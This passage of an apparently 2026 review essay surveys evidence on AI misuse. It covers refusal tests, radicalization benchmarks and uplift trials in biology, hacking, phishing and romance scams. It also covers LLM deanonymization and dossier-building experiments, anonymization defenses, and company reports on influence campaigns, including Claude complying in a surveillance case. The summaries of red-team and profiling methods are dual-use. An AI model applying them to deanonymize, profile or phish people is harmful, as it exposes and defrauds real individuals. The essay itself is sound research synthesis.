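In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would refuse two overt requests. One was for fundraising material for Hamas, and the other was for ways to launder drug money, supposedly for a novel. All three chatbots refused both, but a terrorist fundraiser can hide his purpose completely.

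The six refusals offer limited reassurance, and only about requests this blunt. Even if chatbots complied with 39% of such requests, six refusals in a row would happen about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Blazakis himself calls the testing rudimentary and points out that real fundraisers would pose as a humanitarian charity. Almost all requests for charity appeals are legitimate, so no sensible refusal policy would block them. Catching the fraud would depend on tracing the money or recognizing the organization behind the appeal.

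### Conversations about grievances

These tests all start with a user who already wants something harmful. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, built its Elevate benchmark to study an earlier stage, when a person is exploring an ideology or airing a grievance. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the benchmark, told Jankowicz (*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, 2026) that most safety work had focused on attack planning, weapons and propaganda, and that her team wanted to know how chatbots might affect a person's motivation.

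*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes tests of 11 chatbots in long conversations with simulated users. Windeler and Rice say they chose long conversations because safeguards can break down over many turns and chatbots tend to become more sycophantic. In some conversations, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognize when to refuse or withhold part of an answer. In others, the user vents, and the chatbot should avoid making the grievance more extreme. A panel that included people who work with former extremists checked whether the scenarios were realistic.

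A chatbot failed a conversation when most of the judges decided it had. The team didn't require a unanimous decision because even specialists disagree about when an angry conversation becomes dangerous. Asking for a bomb is plainly harmful, but hating a government is legal and common, and a chatbot that treated every angry user as a future terrorist would insult many people. A failure on this benchmark is therefore more an assessment of the chatbot's judgment than a measure of danger.

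Elevate comes closest to testing the idea that chatbots encourage lone extremists by agreeing with them. It can show that a chatbot endorses a violent idea or introduces one itself, but the user is simulated, so it can't measure the effect on a real person.

### From willingness to success

A refusal test measures only how a chatbot responds, and a plot can still fail at many points after that. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI might give attackers more information faster but was unlikely to make attacks more successful. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but not necessarily a rise in the total number of attacks.

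That is a forecast, and the tests neither support nor refute it. They are most useful for comparing how safeguards perform across models, across successive versions of a model, and when users state their purpose honestly or lie about it. They also provide a kind of upper limit on uplift, because models could add nothing to a part of a plot if every available model refused every version of the request. The results above show that models are not close to refusing that consistently, so the size of the uplift depends on what people manage to do with the answers.

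### Terrorism in reviews before release

Official reviews of new models concentrate on other dangers. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The government's testing agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They cover terrorism only where it overlaps with one of these areas, so they don't cover an attack with a knife, a gun or a vehicle.

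In August 2026 Heath, who runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, found much the same elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't list terrorist use as a separate risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. A bill in the US Congress would require annual assessments of terrorists' use of AI but would not require developers to run tests.

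The companies also do some testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism among its categories of disallowed content, and Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but neither company defines extremism in those documents. Heath also found that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of unconventional weapons.

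These priorities are defensible because a pandemic or a crippled power system could kill far more people than a stabbing, and reviewers have limited time. But ordinary attacks are far more common, and the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark found models least guarded on some of the subjects that official reviews leave out. Adding those subjects would take little work compared with a biological weapons evaluation, since much of it is asking questions and grading answers. The results would be more informative if reviewers also recorded what a person could find without the model.

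Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the auditors' report, plans at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027, according to Raw Story. She wants to block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police.

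## Trials comparing people who use a model with people who use search

A human uplift trial is the most direct test of whether a model helps people do more than they could with a search engine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, then randomly give half of them a model plus the internet and the other half the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know who used a model mark the results. A good report gives the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, which is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

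If grading isn't blind, a grader who expects the model to help might score its users too generously. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes another risk, that fluent, wordy answers from a model may raise scores without making anyone more capable.

Keeping the control group away from AI is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. Researchers can block AI answers in search, but then they are comparing the chatbot with the internet of a few years ago. If they allow AI answers, they measure what a chatbot adds to the search engine a plotter would use, and the uplift will probably look smaller.

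### Why finding no difference can mean little

RAND published an early exercise of this kind in 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model, using models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But with only 15 teams, the exercise could easily have missed a real benefit.

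A trial with 153 people can still be too small to show whether models help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

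The researchers had expected far more people to finish. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Partial progress was more informative, because more people achieved it. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is only suggestive. The search baseline includes videos as well as text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

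Written tasks have produced much larger differences. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems they could answer at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

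The gain from using a model was fourfold on written tasks and an uncertain 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that grading written plans overstates how much a model helps people carry them out. This matters for crime, where researchers can usually grade only written plans safely. However, both trials used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. People may also gain more as they learn to use models, since models working alone often outscored the novices using them in Zhang and colleagues' study.

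### Planning violence and other crimes

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to plan a shooting, a stabbing or a stalking campaign with or without a model. Such a trial would raise an ethical problem, because participants would be rehearsing the crime and the best plans might work. A safe substitute is also hard to find. A laboratory can replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one and keep most of the steps the same, but choosing a victim has no equally obvious harmless version. Governments and companies may have run such trials in secret, since a detailed report could help attackers.

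Gupta and colleagues, a team of Amazon researchers and outside specialists, studied the planning of mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants with limited technical education received a fictional attacker's life story and motives, then wrote a plan in that role. Some used only a search engine, while others had a model from the start. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan graded its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

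Another group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. The researchers treated the improvement as a separate kind of uplift. But nobody revised a plan without a model, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. Even the comparison between separate groups measures only experts' opinions of plans that nobody carried out, and it provides little evidence about knife or vehicle attacks, which need hardly any technical knowledge.

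The closest trial on a more ordinary crime is about hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three practice attacks to complete, and half of the people had AI tools. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks, so those tasks were unlikely to reveal any benefit from AI.

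AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which fits Klempner's argument that patient help keeps beginners from giving up. Among novices who completed a task, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this is weaker evidence because it leaves out everyone who failed, so the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned.

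Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That trial is therefore closer to what a user gets from a guarded commercial service. The laboratory trial ran with the developers' safety filters switched off, so it is closer to what a user gets from a model with fewer protections.

### Phishing messages

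Fraud is easier to study, because researchers can send people a deceptive message whose link leads only to an explanation. Most of these studies test phishing messages, which pose as legitimate ones to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. The experiments randomly assign recipients to different messages, whereas an uplift trial would randomly assign the fraudsters. They therefore show how well a model's messages work compared with others, but not how much a particular criminal would gain by using a model.

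Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12% for an email adapted from ordinary spam, 54% for emails from a human expert, and 54% for emails that a model researched and wrote by itself. It was 56% when a person could correct the model's work. The automated emails cost about four cents each, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes.

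This was a big change from Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which emails designed by people easily beat those written by GPT-4. The tie with the expert is limited evidence, because with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is around 28 percentage points either way. The expert also wrote a single email for the whole group, while the model wrote a different one for each person, so a skilled human who tailored every message might have done better.

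In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails written by people and by language models to 7,741 employees of a German university. A senior researcher wrote personalized emails to 100 of them, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing. Small open-weight models did the same for 3,310 others. The remaining staff received a generic email, written by either a person or a model.

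| Experiment | People | Generic email | Model's email | Human expert's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

Click rates cannot be compared across rows because the recipients and the emails differed. For example, the German staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming.

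Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by a model almost triples the click rate, but their data suggest a smaller effect. Only people with public information online could receive a personalized email, and most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers also randomly chose 600 people with public information to get generic emails. These people were split into several groups, whose click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. On this fairer comparison, the model's personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7.

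The emails did not work better when the models had more information about a person. People with the most public information were the least likely to click, apparently because the models' emails to them strayed from the concrete details. Similarly, extra personal data added little to political persuasion, though larger models might use the data better.

The model's emails got fewer clicks than the human expert's but were cheaper to produce. Each email cost less than three cents and 10% of them got a click, so a click cost about 30 cents. The expert, a researcher, spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. Someone pursuing one victim would do better to write the email himself if he had the skill. The model is far more useful to a fraudster with thousands of targets, because he could never write to them all individually.

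Older adults are frequent victims of fraud, but the evidence on them is thinner. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one. The experiment had no human-written or generic emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people but not that AI makes emails more deceptive. Comparing the 11% with the rates in the table would also be misleading, because most participants received more than one email. The rate per email was 4.5%.

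A click is also only the first step in a fraud. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of the 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The estimate depends on how many clicks lead to a theft, which none of these experiments measured. Models may help less with the rest of a fraud than with writing the email. In UK AISI's 20,000 tests without human users, most answers about fraud carried no more risk than a basic internet search.

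### Longer confidence scams

Romance scams depend on weeks of conversation, which still needed people when Weidinger and colleagues wrote about fraud in 2021. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could hold such conversations. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners without knowing that one was a model. Both partners tried to build a platonic friendship using methods from real scams, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the model more.

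Those percentages represent ten people and four people, a difference of only six. The model also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found one more useful than the other. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better.

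The experiment is still good evidence that a model can keep up a friendly deception for a week, which the tests of small models playing political personas could not show. It is weaker evidence about scams, because the volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, while a scammer's target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

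### A safe trial of planning

Researchers could study planning in the same way with a harmless task that has the structure of a plot, such as organizing a surprise party. Each participant would have three weeks and a small budget to organize a party in an unfamiliar building for a volunteer who had agreed to be surprised at some point that year. Participants would have to gather information, obtain supplies, get the timing right, keep the secret and recover when something went wrong.

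To test how well participants can research a target, researchers could invent several people, scatter facts about them across a closed collection of web pages, and ask participants questions about these people. No real person would be exposed, and graders would know the right answers.

Participants in either task would use the internet alone, the internet and a model, or the internet and an experienced human adviser. Comparing the last two groups would show how close a model comes to the help that members of an organization already have. Referees who saw only the results would judge whether each party had taken place on time and surprised the volunteer. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, the trial would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. If the groups did equally well, the margin of error for the difference between them would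 be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to rule out a large benefit.

A clear gain would show that models help ordinary people complete a complicated project in secret. It would not show that they help with every kind of plot, because a party requires no weapon, and its organizer doesn't risk prison or have to bring himself to hurt anyone. A request for help with a party also shouldn't trigger a model's safeguards, so the result would apply more to models without safeguards than to models with them. Like any uplift trial, this one could not estimate how many more people would decide to attempt a plot.

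## Experiments on profiling and identifying people

Researchers can test profiling more directly than attack planning, because they can take people who have already made their identities public, hide the identifying details, and see whether a model recovers those details. Some experiments test attribute inference, which means guessing facts about a person, such as home town or income, from their writing. Others test deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or anonymous text to a real, named person.

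### Guessing facts about a writer

The best-known study of attribute inference, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for up to eight facts about each user, including age, occupation, location and income. The clues were often indirect. In one illustration, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this maneuver. GPT-4's first guess was right 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%).

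"Right" here means that GPT-4's answer matched the researchers' label. The researchers couldn't ask the users, so they read the profiles and labeled them themselves. If the model and the researchers shared a false stereotype, a wrong answer would have counted as correct. The study therefore can't show that GPT-4 inferred more than a careful reader would, but it does offer evidence that the model was faster and cheaper. Labeling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimated that GPT-4 needed a 240th of the time (about 28 minutes) and a hundredth of the money.

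Later systems have scored about the same on other collections of text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on invented users and 84.6% on another benchmark. The system also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its guesses, which should make its profiles quicker to check. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, notes that most profiling studies use clean, curated material designed to contain sensitive information. Staab and colleagues also drew their comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts, so an average account would probably reveal less.

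### Precision, recall and the people wrongly named

Knowing that someone is a nurse in Portland doesn't identify her. Researchers judge systems that do name people by two measures:

recall = correct identifications ÷ accounts that have a true match

precision = correct identifications ÷ all identifications made

Suppose that 10,000 accounts each have a true match, and a system achieves 50% recall at 90% precision. It names 5,000 people correctly. Those are 90% of the names it gives, so it gives about 5,556 names (5,000 ÷ 0.9), and about 556 of them are wrong. It makes no guess for the other 4,444 accounts.

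The people wrongly named suffer most from these errors. A fraudster who gets a name wrong wastes an email, but a stranger may receive threats meant for somebody else or a visit from the police, and will find it hard to prove that an anonymous account isn't theirs. Whoever runs the system can reduce the errors by accepting only the highest-confidence matches, but will then identify fewer people.

### Matching accounts by the thousand

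Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in stages. A model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as a profession, a city or a hobby. A search compares these clues with those from every candidate and keeps the few closest matches. A model then picks the most likely of these, and the system gives a name only if its confidence is high enough.

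They tested it on three sets of accounts for which they already knew the correct matches. One set paired LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. For the other two, they split each Reddit user's comments into two halves and asked the system to match the halves. The table compares the results with those of an older method, which they adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

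| Task | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' film opinions in different forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' comments at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

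Language models far outperform the older method on ordinary writing, but that method was designed for structured tables of ratings, where the gap is much smaller. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 users. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings per person, GPT-5 identified 99% of the people and the older method over 98%. Given only two, GPT-5 identified 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. Models have improved somewhat on the older method for matching ratings, and have made matching possible for free text, where the older method hardly worked.

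A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line predicts 45% recall among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, though the second figure is for a pool over 1,000 times as large as any tested.

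Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They gave a web-searching agent a summary of a person, but no list of candidates, and asked it to name the person. Of 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly, and among 36 people who had discussed their careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct name on Hacker News cost roughly $1.50 to $6. They say that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time one.

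### Real interviews without an answer key

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who had described published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a joint paper only narrows the search to its authors.

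Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and the team judged nine of the names correct, or 7% of all 125. Lermen cautions in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, that this count relies on manual checking because no ground truth exists. Ko and colleagues linked six of the scientists but can't tell whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither team published the names.

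Counts for the full set of 1,250 interviews also differ. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches (3.4%), while Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 interviews that pointed to one person or a small group. The exact rate is uncertain, since two overlapping teams reached different totals from the same interviews, but both put it at around 4%.

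Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

### How far the datasets flatter the method

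Wen and Li's main experiment shows how much identification depends on the people chosen. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to their own web pages. The best five of 15 model setups identified 47% to 48% of these people, about 14 times the 3.4% identified from the real interviews. Some of that gap may come from the models, since the direct attempts on the real interviews used a small one, GPT-5.4-mini. Most of it is probably because everyone in the synthetic set had public pages that matched what they said, while many ordinary workers have none.

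The Hacker News users were easy to identify for a similar reason. They had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so they weren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and usernames but left in employers, places and interests. They acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids selecting people who reveal themselves, but someone who opens a secret second account may use it to write about different things.

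The film test is the closest to a hard case, because the system saw only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, the system's recall was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The headline figures therefore greatly overstate the risk to people who post little, though perhaps not to people who post constantly.

In all three tests, every account also had a true match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues argue that even if their recall is too high, the rate of wrong guesses should be similar on real accounts. That may be so, but precision would still change, because it depends on how many accounts have a match to find:

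precision = (m × recall) ÷ (m × recall + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of accounts with a match, w is the share of those accounts for which the system names the wrong person, and f is the share of accounts without a match for which it names anyone. In the earlier example m was 1 and w was 5.56%. If 90,000 accounts without a match are added and f is also 5.56%, the system wrongly names 5,000 more people, and its precision falls from 90% to 47%.

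A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. But that would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million, and they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of those produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The calculation shows that some people are very easy to recognize, but it is weak evidence that anyone could search a whole platform without misidentifying many people.

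Tests on everyday material support the same conclusion. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal details but no names, and it identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 colleagues. It also identified the people behind 10 of 40 old AOL search histories, but the researchers had chosen those 40 from about 1.6 million because the searches kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests.

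Newer models may do better than these figures suggest. Wen and Li describe the improvement from GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) to GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) as a qualitative shift. Two of their five best setups used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so refusals by closed models can't prevent this use.

### Locating people from photographs

Models that can read images can also guess where someone took a photograph, though their success depends heavily on the picture. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that many models had a median error of less than 300 kilometers on images from Google Street View. A circle with that radius is nearly as large as Italy, so an error of that size is too large to lead a stalker to a particular street.

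Photographs like those people post online are more revealing. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, which did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 located 50 private selfies far more accurately than untrained people could.

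A model should be compared with an untrained person when the user is a jealous former partner, but with a specialist when the user is a police force or a wealthy client, who can hire one. Other tools can also reveal where a picture was taken or who is in it. Many cameras store the location in the image file, where anyone can read it unless the website has removed it. A face search engine looks for other pictures of the same person, and a caption on one of them may give a name. A model therefore adds most when a picture has no stored location and no visible face, such as a view from a bedroom window.

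### Automated dossiers

A stalker or fraudster often already knows the target's name and wants to find out more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a name and an employer or university, searches the web repeatedly and combines what it finds. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists and compared it with human experts and ordinary chatbots.

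| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 |
| Purpose-built agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 |
| Purpose-built agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 |
| Purpose-built agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 |

Most of the gain came from the purpose-built agent. GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot found fewer facts than the human experts, and some other chatbots were nearly useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning made 17 claims per person, but only 4% were right. Current models are much better at search and planning than these older ones, so a user today may need less purpose-built software.

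The agent's profiles also contained more mistakes than the experts', which had none. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average profile had about 89 correct facts and seven false ones, and with GPT-4.1 it had about 21 false ones. Counting facts exaggerates the agent's advantage, because the title of a publication counts as much as a home address, and the most common facts concerned people's achievements and online accounts. Academics have unusually full public records, and Chen and colleagues call their sample a worst case.

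They then profiled 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. The agent found an average of 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% as accurate. For one volunteer, it combined social media posts to infer a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which any single post had revealed.

Each profile of a computer scientist cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, a human expert's 18 minutes of work per profile would cost about $15. The saving is only about $12 for one target, but someone with 10,000 targets would pay about $30,000 instead of $150,000 and avoid 3,000 hours of skilled work. Unless they checked the profiles, they would also have tens of thousands of false facts.

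Chen and colleagues didn't compare their agent with a data broker, which would be harder to outperform than a human expert because brokers already sell compiled records, including some that no web search would find. The agent's advantage over a broker may be small for basic contact details. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 system that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4%. An agent probably adds most by reading material that doesn't fit easily into a broker's database, such as years of posts about restaurants.

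### Defenses

People usually anonymize text with software that masks names, places and organizations, but this works badly against language models. Staab and colleagues found that after a commercial tool had removed the locations it detected in the Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%. Masking leaves in ordinary descriptions, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years.

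Wen and Li compared several defenses on 143 synthetic interviews, using 12 model setups as attackers. They chose interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, so the attackers' success rates are far higher than they would be for people in general.

| Defense | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other named entities | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
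| Cut passages that a specially trained model marks as risky | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The averages overstate how well masking works, because an attacker can try several models. In 85% of the masked interviews, at least one of the 12 setups still identified the person. False details worked better than masking, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and a researcher couldn't trust an interview full of invented facts.

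The instruction in the last row had the largest average effect, but the weaker models did not follow it, and an attacker who controls the model can leave it out. In 37% of the cases where a model followed the instruction and withheld the name, it had already come across the name in its search.

Careful rewriting protects people better than masking but loses more detail. Li and colleagues tested their own rewriting method on the 53 real interviews they had found identifiable. Masking left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model, while the best versions of the rewriting method left between zero and seven. By their measure, rewriting kept 72% to 76% of the detail a researcher would want, compared with 96% for masking. A method that adds random changes to the wording prevented every identification at its strictest setting, but it also destroyed all of that detail.

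Rewriting can help an organization that is about to publish interviews, but it doesn't help someone who has posted under the same pseudonym for ten years. That person depends on AI companies and websites for protection. Ko and colleagues found that a privacy instruction nearly stopped two models from linking a named person to an anonymous record. The instruction also lowered success on the legitimate part of the task, from 87% to 82% with GPT-5 and from 99% to 45% with Claude 4.5. A similar instruction blocked almost none of the steps taken by Chen and colleagues' agent. Misuse is hard for a company to recognize because steps such as summarizing a page or ranking search results are also ordinary work.

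Websites can limit how fast anyone downloads user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Lermen recommends all three as the most effective short-term measures, but none of these studies measured how much they help. They also can't protect data that has already been copied from the site, such as the Reddit comments in Lermen and colleagues' experiment, which came from public archives. Removing hidden data from uploaded files is simpler. Seven of the 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected still contained such data, in some cases including a location.

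Individuals have fewer ways to protect themselves. Chen and colleagues tried adding text to personal web pages to mislead or distract a model, which worked at most 0.23% of the time. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes using image-generation technology to make photographs harder for models to locate. Some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers used their profiles to request the removal of specific pages, and got both the originals and the copies taken down. But three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone else had published without their consent, and all of them felt they had no control over what was online about them.

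## Recorded misuse for propaganda, crime and surveillance

Experiments show what language models could do for propagandists, fraudsters and spies, but most of the evidence of actual misuse comes from AI companies' published reports on some of the accounts they ban.

### What a company can see

An AI company usually starts an investigation after noticing suspicious activity on its service or receiving a tip. Staff read what the users typed, search the internet for matching material, ban the accounts and write up some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

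An AI company can see a propagandist use its model to plan a campaign and draft posts, but it can't see what happens to the posts after he publishes them. For that, Anthropic relies on public research and data from other companies. It also can't see how people use models that they run on their own computers.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that security firms gain by presenting small experiments as a major trend, and that AI companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports. An AI company may also want to show that it stopped a campaign before it did any harm. Its statements are therefore most believable when they embarrass it, as when Anthropic admitted that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

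Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in its hacking cases by assessing how much faster, larger or deeper AI made each operation. But its investigators have no comparison group, so the estimates depend on their opinion of what the same people would have managed without a model.

### Influence campaigns and their audiences

OpenAI and Anthropic rate propaganda campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. The first five campaigns that OpenAI reported, in May 2024, all rated Category Two or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

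Some of the 2026 campaigns rated higher. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five campaign that OpenAI had disrupted. The other campaigns in the table come from Anthropic's report.

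| Campaign | Main use of the model | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Polishing posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
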